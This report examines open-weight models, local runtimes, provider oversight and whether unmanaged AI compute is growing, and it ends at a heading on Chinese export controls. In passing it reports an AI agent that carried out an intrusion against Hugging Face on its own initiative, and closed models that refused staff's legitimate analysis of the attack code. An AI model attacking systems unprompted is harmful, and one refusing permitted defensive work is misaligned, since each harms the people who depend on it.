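# Open-weight models, local runtimes and the growth of unmanaged AI compute

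## How running an AI model moved from rented services to people's own machines

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. The more familiar way to use AI is through a managed service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the model stays in the provider's data centre and the user sends it questions over the internet. The provider can see who is asking, keep a record, set limits and close the account. Someone who downloads a model can run it on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, often with no provider able to do any of this. Unmanaged compute is hardware that runs an AI model where nobody but the user monitors the use and can stop it.

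Capable open-weight models, and programs that run them on ordinary computers, have both existed since 2023, and people often argue from this that unmanaged compute must be growing. Growth could mean more machines, more work done on them, or a larger share of all AI use, and these don't always rise together. If the number of home machines running models doubled in a year, each as busy as before, while managed services tripled their traffic, unmanaged compute would grow but its share of AI use would shrink.

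### What happens when someone queries a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until it predicts text well. Training produces a file of weights, which together with software to run it makes up the model. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, while the first LLaMA models, which Meta announced in February 2023, have between about 7 and 65 billion.

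Running a trained model to get output is called inference. The software splits the user's text into tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, then runs a long calculation with the model's weights to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 750-word answer takes roughly a thousand rounds. This process doesn't change the weights or require contact with the developer.

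With a hosted model, inference runs on the provider's machines. The user's app sends the text with a credential that identifies an account. The provider's servers check the credential, may screen the text, run the model, return the answer and count the tokens for billing. The weights never leave the data centre. With a local model, the user's own machine loads the weights from disk into memory and runs the inference. The question and answer can stay on the machine, which needs no internet connection once the model is downloaded, and the user pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

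Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which usually reduces accuracy. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 13 billion parameters from 26 gigabytes to about 6.5. A local runtime is a program, such as llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio or vLLM, that loads the weights and runs inference on a machine the user controls.

### What a provider can see and do

An account links requests to a customer, and logs record what the customer asked. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, automated systems that label content as harmful or benign. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Some business customers can get approval to keep their content out of the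 logs. OpenAI still scans these customers' images for child sexual abuse material and retains suspected cases for human review. It also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Providers disagree about how much customer data they need to keep. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who want its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but thought it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI was testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal without showing it the underlying text. Both approaches depend on linking requests over time. A question about weaknesses in a company's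 software and a later one about what security tools can detect may each look innocent alone but look less so together.

OpenAI uses rate limits to cap the number of requests and tokens a customer can use per minute and per day. These limits apply to a whole organisation or project, not to each person in it. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organisation. It says the limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and keep its servers from overloading. On a local machine, the only comparable limit is the speed of the hardware.

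A provider can also intervene in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block certain requests to Fable 5 and pass them to a weaker model, with a notice to the user. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that it reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers of a hosted model cannot inspect the weights or the software around them, so they have few ways to notice such changes. People who run a downloaded copy can at least be sure that the file has not changed.

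Finally, a provider can cut off access to a model it hosts, but no one can do this to a model already stored on people's own disks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a dedicated team investigates misuse of Claude and bans the accounts involved. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to study. A provider can also cut off all users at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

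A developer keeps almost none of this control once someone else has a copy of the weights. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, and that training is part of the file, but anyone who has the file can train the model further. The developer's only other means of control is a licence, and the developer cannot see who is breaking its terms.

A model with public weights can still be managed. Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, and these companies can require accounts, keep logs and set limits much as OpenAI does. Whether a use is unmanaged depends on who operates the machine and what that operator can see, and some cases are hard to classify.

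### Open weights and open source

Journalists and developers often call downloadable models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, requires a licence that doesn't discriminate against groups of people or fields of use. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative argued that Llama 2, Meta's second family of models, failed both requirements because its licence restricted some commercial users and prohibited some purposes.

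Licences for open-weight models vary, even between releases from one company. The research group Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as restricted and the later Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Mozilla also points to a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published its model's weights, data and training code.

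These differences matter greatly to anyone who wants to study or rebuild a model, but less to the growth of unmanaged compute, because running a model at home requires only the weights and a runtime. A restrictive licence may deter a company with a legal department, but it does little to restrain a private user whom the developer cannot see.

### From a leak to a supply of models

Researchers shared language models long before 2023. Google published BERT under a permissive licence in 2018, but it was not built to answer prompts. Most of the models that caught the public's attention after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 were available only as services. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights, case by case, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. In Meta's own tests, the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, a model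 more than thirteen times its size, on most standard benchmarks.

The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone uploaded the weights to a file-sharing network, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta got Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, to take down copies, and later had the code-hosting site GitHub remove a script that downloaded the weights. But a file-sharing network has no single host that a company can ask to remove files. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, described an argument that has continued ever since, between supporters of openness who wanted outsiders to be able to test models for flaws and critics who feared what bad actors would do with them. Meta said it would continue with open research.

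The leak gave people the weights but no easy way to use them, because Meta's software required Nvidia graphics processors. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which used 4-bit quantisation to run LLaMA on a MacBook. He wrote in his notes that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly, but it did. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) recalls running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop one night and the 13-billion one the next morning. He credits Gerganov with starting the local-model movement. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

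Two releases in July 2023 extended local models beyond hobbyists with leaked files. Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang first released Ollama on 8 July. It lets people download and run a model by typing its name, and came to use llama.cpp underneath. Ten days later Meta published Llama 2 for general download, in versions of up to 70 billion parameters. Most businesses could now lawfully use a Meta model for commercial purposes. The main exception, which Robison (2023) highlighted in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, was that companies with about 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The terms also forbade anyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model.

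Over the following year, Meta's releases came close to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a combined index of benchmarks to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. By this measure, the largest version of Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters and came out in July 2024, was 71 days behind at launch.

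### DeepSeek and the Chinese lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in text before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1-preview four months earlier, and Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at launch. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that no open model had caught up with o1 on those tasks even after eleven months.

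Sources also disagree about how much R1 mattered in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, assert that "no one" used it for economically valuable work. They contrast it with two Chinese models of 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. "No one" is probably too strong. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows DeepSeek's R1 and V3 dominating downloads among large open models in data up to December 2025, and calls such models crucial for American start-ups that want to build their own. Downloads are weak evidence of paid work, though, and the 2026 paper seems right that the newer models are far more useful.

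By then the lead in open models had passed to China. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 but did not continue the family. Its next major model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was available only as a service. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced Llama as the default choice for many uses and was also the most downloaded. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every open model people had been discussing over the previous year was Chinese, whereas earlier it had almost always been a Llama. American companies still released some open-weight models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Amazon released a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

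### The gap in late 2026

Measurements show that open models remain some months behind closed ones, although Lambert also noted that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In December, anyone with enough hardware could therefore run a model roughly as good as the best public service at the start of September. The comparison leaves out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

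Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The lag varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking and related tasks, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

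The measured lag of open models also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, intentionally or not, which would mean the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag.

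These figures describe the best model that anyone can download, and such models are too large for most people's computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched frontier performance within a year or less.

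## What counts as unmanaged compute

In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported that about 175,000 machines running Ollama were reachable from the public internet. It found them with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices. Its report, *Silent Brothers*, described the machines as an "unmanaged, publicly accessible layer of AI compute infrastructure", and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, who worked on the study, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* that "no one is in charge". *Silent Brothers* linked the machines to the spread of open-weight models and the growing maturity of local runtimes.

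The 175,000 machines are unmanaged as a group, since no single company or government controls them all, but this is less true of individual machines. Some were in the data centres of large cloud companies, which can switch off a customer's server, and SentinelLABS called the layer "unevenly managed" in its conclusion. The study also covered only machines that strangers could reach, while most people who run a model at home probably keep it to themselves. Judging whether unmanaged compute is growing requires a more exact definition.

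### Ownership, sight, control and exposure

"Unmanaged" can refer to any of four things that vary independently: who owns the hardware, who can see what people ask the model, who can stop them, or whether strangers can reach the machine.

Ownership matters least in deciding whether compute counts as unmanaged. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) says a company's "private cloud" can be one that another company owns and operates in a different building. A customer who rents a server from a cloud company decides what runs on it, and a phone's maker may decide which AI model comes with the phone even though the user owns it.

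Being able to see how a machine is used is also different from being able to stop that use. A cloud company can shut down a server without being able to read its contents. A researcher who scans the internet can see which models an exposed machine offers, but has no authority to turn it off and often cannot tell who owns it.

Changing a single setting can expose a local model to other computers. By default, Ollama listens only at 127.0.0.1, an address that a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines cannot send it prompts. Ollama's documentation explains how to change the address so that other computers can connect, or how to let requests in through a tunnelling service. Anyone who finds the machine can then use its model unless a firewall or login prevents it. According to a 2025 report by Netskope, which sells network security software, Ollama had no built-in login, so owners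 had to add their own.

A model can run locally and still depend on outside services. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading inference across many organisations' machines, warns that a locally hosted model may need a foreign login service, send usage data elsewhere or stop working when a remotely hosted control service is unavailable. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, promotes a tool that collects usage records in one central view even when all inference runs on a laptop.

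The same post notes that ordinary local use is missing from the data of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Internet scans miss it too, because the machine doesn't respond to outside connections. A machine can therefore be unmanaged without being exposed to the internet. A public server can also be managed, if the company running it logs every request and bans abusers.

Unmanaged compute is hardware running inference where no party other than the user both monitors the use and can stop it. The user is whoever sends the prompts. A party monitors the use if it receives the prompts and answers in a form it can check, even if it keeps no record of them. It can stop the use if it can close the account, shut down the server or disable the model. Managing compute requires both, because a party that can stop the use but cannot see it has little reason to act until someone complains.

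Whether a machine counts as unmanaged compute depends on what it is doing at the time. A laptop counts when it runs Qwen offline, but not when its owner uses ChatGPT. The owner of an exposed host could cut off a stranger who is using the model. But SentinelLABS describes these hosts as open to anyone, with no login or monitoring of use, so the stranger's use is normally unmanaged too.

### Hard cases

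An open-weight model that a customer uses through a hosted API is managed, though sometimes lightly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and to closed models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes different storage rules for these models. With exceptions for some business customers, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models if a classifier flags it. AWS exempts gpt-oss from this storage, but it may still check gpt-oss requests automatically and can suspend customers who break its terms.

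A program on the user's own machine can also send prompts to a managed service. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) introduced models that "behave like regular models" in the user's local software but run on Ollama's servers. They require an Ollama account, and users can turn the cloud features off. The company says that it doesn't see prompts that people run locally, and that it processes cloud prompts without storing or logging their content. Since it receives the cloud prompts and can presumably close the account, that use is managed. This can mislead anyone counting machines, because an ordinary laptop running Ollama may offer a model with 480 billion parameters, which is too large for its memory.

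A company that runs an open-weight model on its own cluster and logs its employees' requests is managing their use. The model's developer doesn't see the requests, but the employer can read the logs and withdraw access. It is less clear whether use of other shared clusters is managed. Stanford, for example, gives its researchers instructions for running Ollama as a scheduled job on its Sherlock cluster. The university can presumably cancel the job, but if no one else receives the researcher's prompts, the use is unmanaged.

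Whether a system counts as managed also depends on whether the concern is employees' conduct or the organisation's own. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified networks with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Supervisors might check every employee's prompts while nobody outside checks what the government does with the model. Such a system is managed if the employee is treated as the user, which makes sense when assessing misuse by individuals but not misuse by the state.

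An employee who runs a model on a work laptop without permission is usually creating unmanaged compute, even though the employer owns the laptop. Netskope calls the use of AI without the IT department's knowledge or approval "shadow AI", and says that on-premises installations are typically the hardest kind to discover. Its customers can search their network logs for the names that Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp send in their web traffic. A match can show that someone has the software, but the logs probably won't include prompts that never leave the laptop. The use becomes managed only if the employer can both check the prompts and block the program.

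The most disputable case is a rented server on which the customer installs vLLM. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can easily cut off a customer's account, and can probably recognise very large training or inference jobs from data they already collect. But they cannot check which model a customer is running, or what it is doing, without looking at the customer's code or data. AWS rules out such inspection on the servers it rents through its EC2 service, saying in *Isolate data from your own operators* that no AWS employee or system can read their memory.

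This use is unmanaged by the definition above. But the provider knows who is paying and can end the rental, and someone who thinks that is enough would call all rented hardware managed. The choice of definition could greatly change the total, so any count of unmanaged machines should list rented servers separately.

Product names can mislead. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* uses "managed compute" for virtual machines that the customer manages. When Microsoft runs the model itself, it calls the arrangement a "serverless API".

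Phones raise a similar problem to rented servers, because a phone maker may control a model without seeing how people use it. Google's AICore software runs a small model called Gemini Nano on Android phones and updates it in the background. Google's *About Android AICore* says the phone processes prompts without sending them to Google and can do so offline. Apple reserves the right to change, suspend or disable any part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, though the usage limits it describes apply to features that rely on its servers.

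Use of a model that came with a phone is unmanaged for the same reason as use of a rented server, but it is not evidence that open-weight models are making unmanaged compute grow. The phone's owner didn't choose the model or download a runtime, and a count that included phones would mostly measure how many people had bought recent phones.

### The argument for growth

The argument that open-weight models and easier software are making unmanaged compute grow has five premises:

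1. Developers keep releasing capable open-weight models.
2. Software makes these models easy to run.
3. Hardware that people own can run them well enough to be useful.
4. Enough users prefer running a model themselves to renting access to one.
5. Nobody other than the user manages what runs this way.

Premise 1 concerns the supply of open-weight models. If releases stopped, the conclusion would weaken slowly, because existing copies would keep working and people could still modify them. But those copies would fall further behind hosted models each month, and new users would have less reason to download one.

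Whether Premise 2 holds determines how many people can use the models developers release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had official deployment guides and quantised versions for local use. OpenAI directs users of gpt-oss to guides for running it in Ollama and vLLM. Without such help, local models would still appeal to hobbyists and companies with engineers, as LLaMA did in its first weeks, but most other people would never try one.

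If premise 3 failed, people could still rent servers, but the argument for growth would then depend on counting a rented server as unmanaged, which is the most disputable of the hard cases. The conclusion would hold only for readers who accept that classification. It would also be much weaker, because cloud companies can at least identify a paying customer and act on a complaint.

The first three premises show only that people could run their own models. Premise 4 is needed to show that they do, because the other three could be true even if most of the downloaded files sat unused. Netskope reported in July 2026 that 41% of organisations were using Ollama, and cited control over data and lower cloud costs as reasons for the growing popularity of local models. But this figure comes from a security vendor's own monitoring, and it counts organisations rather than people or prompts. A bank where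 three programmers tried Ollama could count as much as one that used it for all its customer service. Netskope's 2025 report found that people were downloading files from Hugging Face in 67% of organisations, but that they made up only 0.3% of users on average.

Premise 5 turns a claim about local AI into one about unmanaged compute. Developers cannot revoke access to downloaded copies of a model, as OpenAI acknowledges of gpt-oss. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But he rated the methods for large commercial providers and treated local use as a gap in their coverage. The methods also depend on the cooperation of whoever deploys the model, who on a home computer is the user.

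Developers lose control of open-weight models after release, but employers, cloud companies and runtime makers might still manage some of how the models are used. If they did so widely, local AI could grow quickly while unmanaged compute grew slowly or even shrank.

Even if all five premises are true, they describe conditions that allow unmanaged compute to exist. If those conditions stay the same, the amount of unmanaged compute might too. Growth also requires something to still be changing. For example, small models might be improving, memory might be getting cheaper, or many people who would benefit from a local model might not have tried one yet.

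The premises best support growth in the number of machines. The amount of work also rises only if people keep using those machines, since a model that someone tries once and forgets adds almost nothing. The premises include no comparison between local use and managed services, so they do not establish that unmanaged compute's share of all AI use is rising. Managed services benefit from many of the same advances, since a hosting company can offer the same open-weight models on faster hardware.

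Netskope found that the average organisation's weekly prompts to AI apps rose from 1,498 to 4,731 in the year to July 2026. Most of these probably went to hosted services. If so, local use in those organisations would have had to roughly triple to keep its share of the total.

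## Will capable models keep being released for download?

Developers released capable open-weight models throughout 2026, and no foreseeable law or commercial pressure seems likely to stop all of them soon. The first premise of the argument for growth will therefore probably hold for the next year or so. Its weak point is that the supply depends on a few companies. Chinese laboratories build most of the largest models, and Alibaba alone accounts for nearly half the downloads in the most careful count.

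### The releases of 2026

*Four weeks of open weights* (2026), compiled from Hugging Face's data, covers fifteen notable releases between 16 June and 14 July. They range from a speech model with 556 million parameters to Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, later in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September. In September, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open-weight models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations.

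The best of these models are very good at programming and much weaker at science. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives results from DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model uses the same agent program. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored less than 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

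Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April but partly returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that takes up less than 20 gigabytes when quantised. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which is about the same size, the next day. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about Hugging Face's summer report, describes both models as aimed at local use and at agents. Mistral and the American start-up Reflection also released notable models in the autumn.

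Small models like these matter more to home users than Kimi K3 does, and they mostly come from different companies. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), another summary of the summer report, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Alibaba covers the full range of sizes. Home users would therefore notice much sooner if Alibaba stopped releasing weights than if Moonshot did. Without new Moonshot releases, the best downloadable model would be less capable, but most laptops would run the same models as before.

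American companies release few large original models that could replace Chinese ones. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from an American laboratory had fewer than 130 billion parameters. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, often converted or tuned for particular chips. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, the number of large American releases would therefore fall too.

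### How much people download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most careful count of downloads. It tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2025, people and programs had downloaded these models 339 million times from Hugging Face. A year later the total was 2.04 billion, six times as high. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the total, or 46%.

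The true increase may be smaller. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from August 2025 onwards, so the later months still include them. They also give a total of more than 3 billion downloads for the whole period and don't explain why it differs from the 2.04 billion. In the worst case, where the removed spikes account for the entire difference and all came before March 2025, downloads slightly more than doubled in the year instead of growing sixfold. Downloads did grow within the unfiltered data, where the combined figure for Qwen and eight other leading developers rose from about 149 million in December 2025 to 225 million in February 2026, though a new Qwen release probably raised the second figure.

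Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which many ordinary computers can run, made up about 75% of the downloads, partly because developers release so many of them. To compare models fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads sixty days after release, compared with about 1.5 million for the tenth most popular model in its class, so it scored roughly 4. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after thirty days. Few individuals own hardware that can run a model of that size, so companies and hosting services probably made most of those downloads.

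Hugging Face's own figures show very small models much further ahead. According to the AI Wire, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. In *The ATOM Report*, the share below 1 billion is probably closer to 10%. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters account for 33.8% of its downloads and models of 1 to 5 billion account for almost as many, which leaves little of the 75% for smaller models.

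The two counts differ because they cover different models. Hugging Face included every model whose size it knew, including embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is three-quarters of the total Lambert and Brand recorded over more than two years for all the models they counted, which exclude embedding models. Their narrower count is the better guide here because the argument for growth concerns models that people might use instead of ChatGPT or Claude.

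Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, published weekly download figures for 851,000 models of all kinds from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) drew on this work in its spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Some users moved to far larger models while the typical download stayed small. The study's total of 2.2 billion downloads cannot be on the same basis as Hugging Face's summer figures, which show more than half as many for one model in seven months. Comparing the two would therefore give a false growth rate.

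The number of models on the site is an even weaker measure of supply. It nearly doubled in 2025, to more than 2 million, and rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. Most of these models are hardly used. In the summer report, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In the spring report, only about half had fewer than 200. Even if no model added since then had been downloaded, that share would have risen to no more than two-thirds, so Hugging Face probably changed its method between the two reports. AI agents also inflate the number of uploads. In September, they created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, the folders that hold models, datasets and apps.

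### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. Many developers test their software automatically whenever they change it, and each test may fetch the model again. One team can produce thousands of downloads this way without anyone using the output. This inflates the figures for small models most, because they need the least computing power to run in tests.

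Downloads can also greatly understate use. A company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and let thousands of employees use it. Cloud companies also keep their own copies. Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other sources, such as the Chinese site ModelScope and Ollama's own library, which supplies many of the people who run models at home. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27% of the traffic among OpenRouter's most-used open models by January, but its downloads showed no comparable surge.

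Lambert and Brand find that downloads correlate strongly with the other available data on use. This is good evidence about which model families are gaining ground, although there are exceptions. Meta's models had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models by August 2025, yet Llama was still second in total downloads the following March. The correlation also cannot show how many machines run the models. A sixfold rise in downloads could mean six times as many users, or the same users running their test systems six times as often.

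Downloads therefore show that people are getting these models and that interest in them is growing, but they don't show how many machines run the models, and they are even weaker evidence of how much work those machines do.

### Why developers give weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and a download earns the developer nothing. Most developers of large open models hope to make money from a related product or service, such as paid access to a hosted copy, cloud services or hardware. Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so most people who want to use it will pay someone to run it, and its developer, Moonshot, can hope to get some of that business.

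Free weights also attract outside developers. By autumn people had made more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, and each one gives others a reason to support Qwen in their own tools. Open weights also let foreign customers use a Chinese company's model without sending data to its servers, which some would refuse to do. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, names Airbnb as an American company that built its customer service agent on Qwen.

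Licences fit this strategy. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow commercial use and modification. Only 29% of American models of that size had one of these licences, while 41% had the developer's own terms and 30% had no clearly stated licence.

Chip companies perhaps have the most durable motive to keep releasing models, because anyone who runs one needs the hardware they sell. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any company besides these two, and tuned many of them for their own chips. Many of AMD's uploads were conversions of other developers' models, and it released no original model above 100 billion parameters, so these counts overstate how much is new. Nvidia trained large models of its own, including Nemotron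 3 Ultra, which has 561 billion parameters.

Some governments want models that do not depend on a foreign company. In 2025 South Korea chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive national models, and by February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Public money could fund some releases even if companies no longer had a commercial reason to release models, though these would probably not match the best Chinese models.

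### What could stop the releases

The most obvious threat is that laboratories will stop releasing their best models for commercial reasons. Releasing weights helps a laboratory that is behind by attracting attention and users that its hosted service might not. A leading laboratory has more to lose, because any hosting company can sell access to the model at a lower price without paying for the training. If Moonshot or Alibaba caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, it might keep its best model private.

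Chinese developers seem to want to earn more from their models. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised the price of output from its hosted service by between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August, and calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. Releasing free weights may no longer have been bringing in enough revenue to cover its cost, or DeepSeek may have found that it could charge more even though the weights were free. Z.ai, which had used the MIT licence for earlier large models, released GLM-5.3 under its own licence. Developers can also sell access to a model before releasing its weights. Officials in Washington were already worried about Kimi K3 about a week before Moonshot published the weights. A longer delay would make local models more out of date but would not end the supply.

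Open-weight developers may also depend on closed models more than they admit. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic reported in October that others had attempted this with Claude on an industrial scale (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Its response included stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much distillation contributes, but if it explains much of how open models keep up, such defences could widen the gap with closed models even while releases continue.

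#### Fear of misuse

The better open models get at hacking, the harder it is to justify releasing them. A developer that publishes weights cannot step in later, so it has to be confident in advance that the worst users will not do too much harm. A cautious developer might reasonably decide against release, but capable models would stop being released only if every laboratory that had one decided the same.

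Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face's summer report describes an AI agent that carried out a sustained intrusion against the company on its own initiative. When staff tried to analyse the captured attack code, leading closed models refused to help because of their safety rules, so staff finished the analysis with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The case shows that over-cautious safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but a hosted model with special access for verified defenders would also have solved the problem.

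The US government has so far treated open models lightly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported that the resulting framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August, left out American open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua (新华网), adds that these models could still face testing later if their abilities increased sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. The testing is voluntary, so including them would be more likely to delay American releases than to prevent them.

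#### American measures against Chinese models

American officials worry more about Chinese releases. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options they considered after Kimi K3 appeared, including limits on government purchases and official security warnings. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. According to Zhou, it had not done so by mid-October. In November officials were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support.

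These measures would mainly reduce demand from companies. A disclosure rule would not affect someone who runs Qwen on a home computer, and it would give Alibaba little reason to stop publishing. An Entity List decision could matter more if it led American sites to remove Chinese models, because most people find them on Hugging Face. Users could still turn to ModelScope or to copies elsewhere, but fewer would do so, and local runtimes would need new download sources.

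Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face*, an August article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The article describes concern among developers and adds that the risks for Chinese open-source AI are growing. Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in keeping models available for download, but it also depends on the US government for permission to export its best chips. That could make it quicker to comply if officials asked it to restrict Chinese models.

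#### China's draft export controls

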